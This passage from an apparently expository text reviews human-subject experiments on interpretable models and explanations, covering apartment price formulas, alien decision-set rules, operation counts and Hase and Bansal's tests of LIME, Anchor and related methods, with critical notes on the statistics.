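| Deviation | 155 | 144 | 164 | 151 | – |
| Prediction error | 233 | 232 | 248 | 234 | 331 |
| Participants | 248 | 247 | 247 | 256 | 252 |

The visible two-feature model was by far the easiest to simulate. The planned test compared its group with the other three combined and gave t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where t is the difference divided by its standard error and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect.

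Still, $132,000 is a large error for people with the formula in front of them. Anyone who did the sum and rounded it would have had an error of zero. The explanation is the model itself, so its fidelity is perfect and the error must come from the participants. They may have misunderstood the formula, or not bothered with the arithmetic for a flat payment of $2.50.

The black-box groups learned from examples alone, so they are close to a no-explanation baseline. Compared with them, displaying two coefficients lowered the average error by $74,000, while displaying eight raised it by $22,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later compared the visible eight-feature group with the other three groups combined and found it worse at simulation (t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001). That comparison is a little unfair, since the other three include the group with the easiest model. A rough calculation from the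 published averages puts the gap between the visible and black-box eight-feature models at about two standard errors in this experiment and three in the next, so the harm is probably real but much smaller than the test suggests. One of the eight coefficients may have confused people because it lowers the predicted price for each additional room, to adjust for the overlap between rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

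Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had predicted that people with the visible two-feature model would deviate less from its prices than people with the black-box eight-feature model. The average deviation was $155,000 for the visible model and $151,000 for the black-box model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The standard error is only about $6,000, so the study would probably have detected a substantial difference. People would have done better by following the model more, because its displayed prices for these ten apartments missed the sale prices by an average of $165,000, less than any group's average error.

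Participants with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its prices than those with the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001). But their estimates were no closer to the model's, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its mistaken valuation of $1.5 million than people with a black box did (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). This surprised the researchers, who had preregistered only that the groups would differ but had expected people who saw the coefficients to be better at noticing the mistake. The group with two visible features, which was best at simulating the model, valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average, barely below the model's figure.

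The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. Deviation did not differ significantly between the four groups (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379), yet people who saw coefficients had larger prediction errors (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). These results are hard to reconcile because, for any estimate between the sale price and the model's price, a dollar closer to one is a dollar further from the other, so both measures should show much the same effect. People without a model came closer to the sale price than people with one, although they had done far worse on ordinary apartments.

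Participants in these experiments partly corrected the models' mistakes. Every group's average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was below the model's price, and on the two-bathroom apartment, people with a model still had smaller errors than the model itself. But they corrected the mistakes too little, and visible coefficients made them correct the larger one even less. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a later simulation study, overstates this result when it says that participants could not correct the mistakes of any of the models.

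Few people outside New York know what its apartments cost, so the second experiment divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices. The results for 750 new participants were much the same. Simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and $20,000 to $26,000 for the others, and again people followed the two-feature model no more closely (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). People who saw coefficients again corrected the three-bathroom price less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). This time the researchers had predicted that direction, which makes the finding considerably more convincing. The visible eight-feature group had the largest prediction error in both experiments, but in the first it exceeded the other groups' error by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average sale price.

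### Estimating the price before seeing the model

A small deviation can mean that someone accepted the model's advice or that they already agreed with it. The third experiment separated these possibilities by asking 1,000 new participants to price all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again with its help. With u₁ for the first estimate and u₂ for the second,

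weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who starts at $1.2 million, sees the model's price of $1.6 million and moves to $1.5 million has a weight of advice of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Someone who starts at $1.5 million and stays there has a weight of zero, though both final estimates are $100,000 below the model's price. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the model's price, so the researchers left those cases out.

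The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the black-box eight-feature model, but the difference was not significant (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Another group saw the black-box prices labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

These planned comparisons vary the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients together. In additional analyses, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated the two and found effects of visibility. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients deviated slightly more from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, they deviated slightly less (p = 0.041) and gave the model's advice more weight (p = 0.001). Because these effects go in opposite directions and there was no preregistered prediction for either, the safest conclusion seems to be that visible coefficients don't reliably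 make people follow a model more or less.

The gap in error correction disappeared in the third experiment. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients deviated from the model about as much as people who didn't (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

A pilot for this experiment hinted that people do learn from visible coefficients. Participants saw the model after each estimate instead of after all twelve. Before seeing the model's price for an apartment, those with the visible two-feature model soon made first estimates closer to it than the other groups did. They had probably started using the $350,000 per bathroom themselves. That helps with an ordinary apartment, but it would lead them to make the same mistake as the model on one with three bathrooms.

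### Information overload and the warning message

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload partly explains why the gap appeared in two experiments but not in the third. They think a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment, so they overlook its odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already looked at every apartment without that distraction.

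The other part is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. People who could simulate the model well had guessed high. Those with a black-box model seem to have assumed that it would account for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a lower anchor. In the third experiment, the screen showed participants their own first estimate instead.

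The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and with it that anchor. The 800 new participants all used the two-feature model, visible or as a black box. For half of them, a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The test included the three-bathroom apartment and a still stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

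| | Visible, no message | Black box, no message | Visible, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 350 square feet | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected less, on both the larger apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and the smaller one (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). Anchoring on a guess at the model's price can't explain this, because nobody made one. With the message, neither gap was significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

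The researchers conclude that the message removed the harm, but they report no test of whether the gap differed between conditions. Finding a significant gap in one condition and a nonsignificant gap in the other doesn't show that the two gaps differ. A rough calculation from their averages and test statistics, assuming a similar spread of answers throughout, puts the difference between the gaps at about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment and 1.4 for the smaller. So the message probably closed the gap for the larger apartment but may only have narrowed it for the smaller one.

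Even if the message worked, this doesn't show that overload was the problem. The message told people what was odd and what to do about it, so it would have lowered high estimates whatever their cause. Visible coefficients might also have given people a reason to accept the price. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 can notice all three bathrooms and still find $1.5 million justified. Similar reassurance may explain why the people who read how their writing assistant worked let more of its errors through.

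The first two experiments also count against overload as the only explanation. If too much information were the cause, people who could see the eight-feature model's workings should have been the worst at catching its mistake. They were the worst at simulating the model, but the group that saw only two coefficients and a subtraction gave the estimates closest to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. Anchoring could explain this, since that group also simulated the model best. The two-part explanation is therefore still possible, but it needs anchoring to explain one set of results and overload to explain another. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, which would have helped to tell overload from persuasion.

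Their practical suggestions don't depend on which explanation is right. They propose warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them. The fourth experiment supports the warning directly. The third gives weaker support for asking for an estimate first, because it also dropped the guessing step and shortened the practice. They did not test hiding the coefficients.

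### How far the findings generalise

The results on simulation are solid for this kind of model, because they come from two experiments with ten varied apartments each and the differences are large. The results on catching mistakes depend on three unusual apartments across all four experiments, two of them invented. All three have more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overprices them. Because thousands of people took part, it's very likely that others would respond to these apartments in the same way, but the experiments don't show how people would respond to other kinds of mistake.

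The model also made large errors on apartments that looked normal. It predicted about $2.0 million for a three-bedroom apartment that had sold for $2.53 million, an error roughly as large as the one on the two-bathroom apartment. Nothing in the list of features revealed that error, so a warning about unusual layouts would not have helped. The experiments tested only whether people catch errors that common sense about apartments is enough to reveal.

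A short formula can describe every step of a linear model's calculation. No such display exists for a large neural network, and explanations of one are usually partial or approximate, so low fidelity would add to the difficulties seen here. The black-box results may transfer more easily to large networks, because participants couldn't know that the hidden model was simple.

The participants were laypeople who used the model once, briefly, with nothing at stake. *Comparables XAI* (2026) suggests that background matters. In that study, people thought aloud while estimating house prices, salaries and energy use. Some less technical participants struggled with the factors of a linear model, though another participant found that kind of explanation reasonable. One participant used the displayed weights to criticise a salary estimate, objecting that a degree should count for little after 25 years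 of work. An estate agent might similarly object to $350,000 for a third bathroom.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the apartment experiments, saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented apartments that would expose the error. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. However, they were looking for a flaw in the model, while their participants were trying to price an apartment.

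## Rule sets of growing size: how long understanding takes

The eight-feature apartment formula was harder to simulate than the two-feature one, but it also had a puzzling negative coefficient, so its length may not have been the only reason. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately and timed every answer.

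Their models were decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those that learning programs produce, and participants could see the whole list while answering. As with the visible apartment formulas, the explanation was the model itself, so any error came from the participant.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

Participants read that a computer system had studied a group of aliens. In one version, it had learned what each alien likes to eat in different settings, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the other, it had learned which medicines suit which symptoms. Participants had to rely on the rules because they had no prior knowledge of aliens, as they might of apartments. Every question concerned a new alien, to discourage participants from carrying over what they had learned about the last one. The two versions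 had the same logical structure, but the stakes were higher in the medical one, where a wrong choice could be fatal.

One item comes from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much the same team. An alien is coughing, it is the weekend, and the system recommends a meal of fruit and grains. The participant has to decide whether the meal fits the rules. One line of the rules introduces a new concept, "windy", for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. The participant has to work out that this alien is windy, see that the last line therefore applies and allows fruit and grains, and look up the recommended ingredients in an on-screen dictionary, which lists rice, for example, as a grain. The meal fits the rules, so the right answer is yes.

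That is a verification question, the only kind in the 2018 study. The 2019 study used three kinds:

- In simulation, people saw the alien's situation and the rules, and chose a meal or medicine that would satisfy it.
- In verification, they also saw a recommendation and judged whether it fitted the rules.
- In the counterfactual question, they learned that one fact about the alien had changed, such as "coughing" becoming "laughing", and judged whether this would turn a good recommendation into a bad one or the reverse.

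The counterfactual question is a close relative of counterfactual simulation, except that people judge a given output instead of predicting a new one.

Lage and colleagues varied three things, each in its own experiment. One experiment varied length, using 2, 5 or 10 rules with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. Another varied the number of intermediate concepts like "windy", from 1 to 5. These were either explicit, with a name and a definition, or implicit, with the definition (such as "coughing or checking the news") written out wherever it was needed. A third varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times.

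With two subject areas, this made six experiments. The researchers recruited 150 people for each through Mechanical Turk, paid them $3 for about 19 minutes, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They excluded anyone who didn't get all three practice questions right within two attempts, along with six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the 900, so the results describe people who could already follow rules of this kind.

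### What each kind of complexity costs

The table gives the estimated effect of each change. Ranges span the estimates for the two subject areas. Times are for correct answers only, and the difficulty rating runs from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard).

| Change | Seconds, 2018 | Seconds, 2019 | Rated difficulty, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 | 0.12 |
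| One more concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Naming concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 | 0.12–0.23 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 | 0.06–0.07 |

In the 2019 paper, new concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. After a correction for the number of tests, adding concepts and naming them each had a significant effect in both subject areas. The effects of length were significant in only one area (the paper's text and table disagree about which), and repetition had no significant effect in either.

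The comparison slightly overstates how much more time concepts take than extra rules. According to a longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants needed every concept to reach the answer. They could skip many of the extra rules, because the facts about the alien appeared three times in the list however long it was. In the 2018 study, an extra rule added about three times as much time as in the later one. Going from two rules to ten added 26 to 30 seconds, and going from one concept to five added 18 to 34 seconds. Both studies show that extra concepts slow people down, but only the later one shows that they do so more than extra length.

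Lage and colleagues expected names to save time by shortening the rules, but people were faster when the rules repeated the whole phrase. The researchers suggest that definitions make a rule set harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. The choice of names may also have slowed people down. "Windy" has nothing to do with coughing, so readers have to go back to its definition. Each concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so names saved little repetition.

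None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in 2019. People who had been asked to put accuracy first probably spent longer on hard items instead of getting them wrong, and the practice questions had already screened out many of those most likely to make mistakes. In 2018, however, accuracy in the medical version fell as the rule sets grew longer but rose with the number of concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the rise may have occurred because some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully.

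More complex rules might still have produced more errors. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) tested people on industrial decisions at three levels of complexity. They took substantially longer with each increase in complexity, but most of the loss in accuracy came between the second and third levels. Taking more time may compensate for complexity only up to a point.

The difficulty ratings mostly followed the times. Four extra concepts added between 0.7 and 1 point, and eight extra rules added 0.4. Lage and colleagues think ratings might therefore be a simple substitute for timing, but they warn that workers on a flat fee earn less per hour on slow questions and could rate them as harder for that reason. These ratings are more reliable than those in the physics video study, because people judged how hard a task had been immediately after doing it rather than whether they had understood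 something.

Counterfactual questions took an estimated 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people generally got more of them wrong. Verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation questions, although they needed only a yes or no. The researchers think people simulated the model first in both cases and then did the extra step. The kinds of complexity ranked the same way for simulation and counterfactual questions, so the researchers suggest using the quicker simulation task in future studies.

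### When a defined concept helps

A name may work better if it leads people to a concept they already have. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students short programs that defined family relationships under meaningless names. The definition of a great-grandparent takes eight rules if it uses only "mother" and "father", but three if a concept for "parent" is added.

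The extra concept, which also had a meaningless name, helped on some problems and not on others. For great-grandparents it raised scores in only one condition, and only with weak evidence (p = 0.09). Recognising the relationship seemed to matter more. On the program for "ancestor", students who could say what it defined answered 5.75 of seven questions correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. In a pilot study, some students wrote names of their own choosing next to the definitions before answering, without being asked. Better students may be better at both naming and answering, but the pilot suggests that students found the names useful.

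A concept can also save work. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people to play a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A player who knows only the rules has to check every reply the opponent could make to find a move that guarantees a win on the next turn. A player who knows the concept of a "pair" (two marks in a line whose third square is empty) can instead look for a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none.

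Ai and colleagues propose that machine-learned rules help only if they are simple enough to learn and take less work to apply than solving the problem from scratch. In their experiments, people who studied rules that met both conditions played better than people who learned from examples alone, while people who studied rules that did not meet them played worse. "Windy" does not save this work, because the reader still has to check whether the alien is coughing.

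### Counting operations

Measures of the time each rule or concept adds apply only to rule sets. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried counting the operations a computer performs to get from the input to the output, which works for any model. At each branch of a decision tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end and makes a comparison, which counts as three operations. The count depends on the input as well as on the size of the tree. In one of their trees, an input that passes through five branches takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32.

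The researchers paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression does the same kind of sum as the apartment formula, then converts the total into a yes or a no. The neural network did three such sums and fed the results into further sums. Worksheets with blanks for intermediate results led people through the arithmetic. The inputs were two, three or five numbers with no real-world meaning, so subject knowledge couldn't help.

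After running each model, participants saw a slightly changed input and gave the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of all correct answers were yes, and half of the changes altered the output, so guessing or repeating the previous answer would be right half the time. The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had made a full effort and who passed a simple addition check.

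| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes running a neural network once. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large. The logistic regressions all had fewer operations than the networks, so we can't tell the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model.

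Operation counts also give every step the same weight. A computer may compare two numbers about as easily as it multiplies −85 by −2.42, but a person finds the multiplication harder. Similarly, in the alien experiments, passing over an extra rule took people about one second, while using an extra concept took about six. Counting operations may be a fair way to compare two decision trees, but it is a poor way to judge whether a tree is easier for people than a formula.

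### Fast answers and slow ones

People answered the question about the changed input much faster than the one about the original input. Slack and colleagues conclude that people were reasoning about the change without rerunning the whole model. That is plausible for decision trees, where 77% of the answers were right. For neural networks, 54% were right, which is not significantly better than chance, so many of the fast answers were probably guesses.

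Speed is hard to interpret because people can trade it for accuracy. Heitz's (2014) review, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this tradeoff in species from insects to primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that an accurate answer needs more information, which takes time to gather, and that people differ in when they stop gathering it. Suppose one clerk applies a bank's rule in 20 seconds and gets 80% right, while another takes 40 seconds and gets 90% right. The second clerk may understand the rule better or may just be more careful. To find out which, a researcher could give both clerks the same time and compare their accuracy, or compare their times at equal accuracy. The alien experiments came close to the second method, because accuracy hardly varied with complexity.

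Combining the two measures into correct answers per minute would reward guessing. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions every two seconds gets 15 right per minute, while someone who takes 40 seconds and is always right gets 1.5. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones brings the guesser's score to zero on average. Lage and colleagues counted only the times of correct answers, which removes just half of the guesses on a yes-or-no question.

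People who get faster with practice may not be learning. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people inferred rules from examples in a series of puzzles. They started answering sooner as the session went on, but their accuracy declined slightly.

Slow answers are just as hard to interpret. In the family-relationship experiment, students who took longer tended to score lower (r = −0.38), so their extra time probably reflected confusion. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes an early design for a visual explanation that made people take 140% longer without improving their performance. People spent much of that time matching patches of the image to parts of the diagram.

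Clinicians' decision times are also hard to interpret. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians who saw an explanation took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with a tool's recommendation and 84 when they disagreed. Without an explanation, the medians were 48 and 61. The paper attributes the fast agreement to over-reliance on the explanations. But some clinicians may have agreed quickly because the case was easy and they had already reached the same view. They also saw the cases with explanations second, after some practice. Knowing how often the fast decisions were wrong would help show whether clinicians relied too much on the explanations.

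*Fool Me Once?* (2024), another clinical study, provides better evidence that people fail to examine explanations closely. Average time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 with combined text and visual explanations, but people spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. If they had noticed the errors and stopped to think about them, they would probably have taken at least slightly longer.

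### Seconds, examples and days

All these studies measured seconds per answer. "Time to understanding" could also mean the number of examples people need before their predictions improve, as with the workers who learned where Marvin fails, or the days of use before their beliefs about a system change, as in the music recommender study. Because each alien had its own rules, the alien experiments measured how quickly people can apply an explanation in front of them and can't show how soon someone would learn a model well enough to manage without the explanation.

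An explanation can improve one of these measures while making another worse. Suppose people need 40 examples, at 30 seconds each, to learn to predict a model well, for a total of 20 minutes. An explanation that adds 10 seconds to each example but halves the number needed would cut the total to just over 13 minutes, but a researcher who measured only seconds per answer would reject it.

How much time people can spend on an explanation depends on the work. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that people must decide quickly at a patient's bedside or in a running plant, but may be willing to spend hours on one explanation in science or when checking for discrimination. An extra 24 seconds for four more concepts would hardly matter to a scientist, but it would matter to a doctor who spends about 40 seconds on a case. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), two clinicians who thought aloud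 while reading explanations averaged from 17 to more than 30 seconds on each, depending on its form, though talking may have slowed them down.

A time limit can also change which explanation is best. The bank's short rule has a fidelity of 80%, and the page of conditions has a fidelity of 95%. With unlimited time, clerks might apply either one correctly 95% of the time. By the earlier formula, they would then predict 77% of decisions correctly with the rule and about 90% with the page. If they had only 20 seconds, enough to finish the short rule but not the page, they would have to guess when given the page and would get 50% right.

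Participants in the alien pilot studies behaved similarly. When time was running out, they answered so as not to risk giving no answer, and accuracy was much lower. Lage and colleagues therefore set no time limit in the main experiments, which suits a comparison of rule sets but doesn't show how people would do under time pressure. A test of explanations for bedside use needs a time limit close to the one doctors face. It should also let participants skip the explanation, since a busy doctor can.

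## Film reviews and income records: isolating the effect of an explanation

A real model, unlike the invented rules about aliens, is often predictable without an explanation, because people know the subject or have watched the model work. Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to measure only what the explanation adds. Students predicted the outputs of a neural network, received explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again.

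The study used two kinds of data, with a network for each. The first network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The second used facts about a person, such as marital status and working hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy.

Thirty-two undergraduates took part, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Two failed a screening test, and the researchers dropped a third who had finished extremely fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with different data and a different explanation method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Each test used one of five methods:

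- LIME approximates the network's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum, much like the apartment formula. Students saw five features with their weights, a baseline and the total.
- Anchor looks for a rule under which the output almost never changes. For another model of the same income data, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the rule that someone who lives in the US, is married and works more than 45 hours a week earns over $50,000.
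- Prototype is a separate network that gives each input the class of the most similar stored example. Students saw that example and the features that mattered most to the match, and they predicted this network's outputs instead of the standard one's.
- Decision Boundary finds a similar input with the opposite output and shows the edits that lead to it, one at a time.
- Composite combines the other four.

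### Two rounds of predictions

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the true answers and the network's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, with neither examples nor explanations in view.

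In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true answer and the network's output. They predicted the network's output for an edited version of each input. In a second round, they repeated the task on the same items, this time with an explanation of each original output. The result of both tests is the accuracy in the second round minus the accuracy in the first.

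### Keeping other causes out of the score

Hase and Bansal built four controls into this design. One was to keep the explained items separate from the test items to prevent leakage, which happens when an explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the model works. LIME's display includes the network's predicted probability, so a student who saw it next to a test item could copy the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a worthless explanation that still leaks the answer, by highlighting the first word of a text for one output and the second word for the other. A student who works out this code can predict every output. In the counterfactual test, students can still see the explanations, but these are for the original input, whose output the students already know.

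Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that explained the same items they tested people on. One of them, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), found that explanations did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. Leakage would have raised the scores of people who saw explanations, so it can't account for that result.

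In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a network to answer questions about a passage by a silly rule, always picking the first appearance of the question's last word. Without explanations, people predicted the network's answer 16% of the time. With the ten most influential words highlighted, they were right 58% or 69% of the time, depending on the highlighting method. The researchers argue that limiting the highlights to ten words controls how much help people get. But these were the words that most affected where the network's answer began and ended, so part of the gain may have come from people finding the answer from the highlights without noticing the rule.

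The next control is a no-explanation baseline. Students averaged 63% before they saw any explanation. After seeing prototypes, they predicted about 73% of the counterfactual items correctly, which is about 23 points above chance but only about 10 above the baseline.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the items by whether the network was right. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and a participant knows the true answer to every question but nothing about the model. If this participant always predicts the true answer, the scores are:

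| 100 test items | Model is right | Model is wrong | Participant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Each half of the balanced set also contains as many positive outputs as negative ones, so always answering "positive" scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the output half the time, so always answering "no change" scores 50% as well.

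A balanced test doesn't measure how well people would predict the model in ordinary use. A student who predicts 80% of the film network's outputs when it is right and 45% when it is wrong would score 62.5% on balanced items but about 73% on ordinary ones, where the network is right 81% of the time. An explanation that raised the 45% to 65% would add ten points to the test score but only about four in ordinary use. The test gives the network's mistakes extra weight, which makes sense if those are what people most need to anticipate.

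The last control was to make students answer every question. Ribeiro and colleagues measured precision, the share of correct answers among the cases that people feel confident about. Someone who answers ten questions out of 100 and gets them all right has a precision of 100%. If they had to guess the other 90, their expected score would be 55%. Precision therefore favours explanations that apply to very few inputs, as an Anchor rule may. It is still useful, because knowing that you can't predict a model is better than being confidently wrong. In their slides on the study, Hase and Bansal accept a penalty for skipped questions as an alternative to forced answers.

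### What the explanations added

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The film and income columns combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data, so every response counts toward two columns.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
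| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Two results are significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05: LIME on income records (+11.25 points, p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (+9.53 points, p = 0.032).

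Neither result remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If all five methods were useless, 20 independent comparisons would still produce one significant result on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would require p < 0.0025 here, or p < 0.005 for each pair of columns taken separately. Hase and Bansal report no correction. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the 39 tests cover ten combinations of method and data, or about four tests each, and so few people give a poor estimate of how much people differ.

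Of the two, I would expect the LIME result to be the more likely to hold up.

Income records all have the same columns, so what a student learns about marriage from one record applies to the next. Sixteen film reviews share few words, and the same word can have opposite effects. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of "not", which raises a sentiment model's score in "not bad" and lowers it in "not good". A student who sees LIME's weight for "not" in one sentence can't tell which other sentences it applies to.

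The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods don't work. Anchor's effect on income records, for example, could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 14. Still, none of the methods made the film network easy to predict. The best average after explanations was 66.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A "bittersweet" film

One item from the counterfactual test shows that an explanation can describe the original output and still be useless for predicting the next one. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. A program then replaced three words with related ones to produce "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," which the network rated negative. After seeing explanations, students gave 7 correct answers out of 13, about the same as guessing, and no explanation method improved accuracy over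 the first round.

LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words, including the three that changed, each with a weight below 0.04. Removing all five words would therefore leave the estimated score at 0.91, which is firmly positive. A student who understood this explanation perfectly would predict "positive" and be wrong. The weights also cover only words in the original sentence, so they give no information about "devoid".

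Anchor's rule was that a sentence containing "bittersweet" is almost certainly positive. The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied. A student might still have got the right answer by wrongly inferring that a sentence without "bittersweet" had to be negative.

Decision Boundary showed a negative example in which the film was "sappy" and "unique with human events", but students could not know whether the network treated "teary" like "sappy". Prototype showed a review of a different film without marking any important words.

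Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary for it. "Bittersweet" may have been enough to make the sentence positive, but students needed to know whether the sentence would stay positive without it. The odd English probably also made the task harder. The researchers concede that no real review would use such wording, but they wanted to test the network on all kinds of input.

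### Ratings that did not predict correct answers

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it revealed the network's reasons for its output. The averages, with 95% intervals, were:

| | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 ± 1.47 | 5.36 ± 0.63 |
| Anchor | 3.86 ± 0.59 | 4.99 ± 0.71 |
| Prototype | 4.45 ± 1.02 | 4.20 ± 0.82 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 ± 0.60 | 4.61 ± 1.14 |
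| Composite | 4.47 ± 0.58 | 5.10 ± 1.04 |

Composite came second for both kinds of data, although its estimated benefit on income records was the smallest of the five. Hase and Bansal compared ratings with performance item by item, using a logistic regression to estimate the chance of a correct counterfactual answer from the rating of the explanation beside it. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Some people generally give higher ratings than others, so Hase and Bansal also compared each film rating with the same student's average. A rating one standard deviation above the student's average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points.

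All three intervals include zero, so the study found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers. But the data don't rule out an effect of 5.2 points per step, which would put accuracy roughly 30 points higher for explanations rated 7 than for those rated 1. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that there is no association. The regression also used correct answers in the second round rather than improvement since the first, and a student might give a high rating to an explanation of an easy item that they would have got right anyway.

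To show that a relationship or difference is negligible, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then show that the true effect is smaller. Shymanski, Brue and Sen did this in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of when to start claiming a US state pension. Their 189 participants chose claiming ages for invented people and then saw the best age. A third also got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later. Another third got empty explanations that restated what they already knew, and the rest got none. People with useful explanations made smaller errors on a later test than people with empty ones, yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

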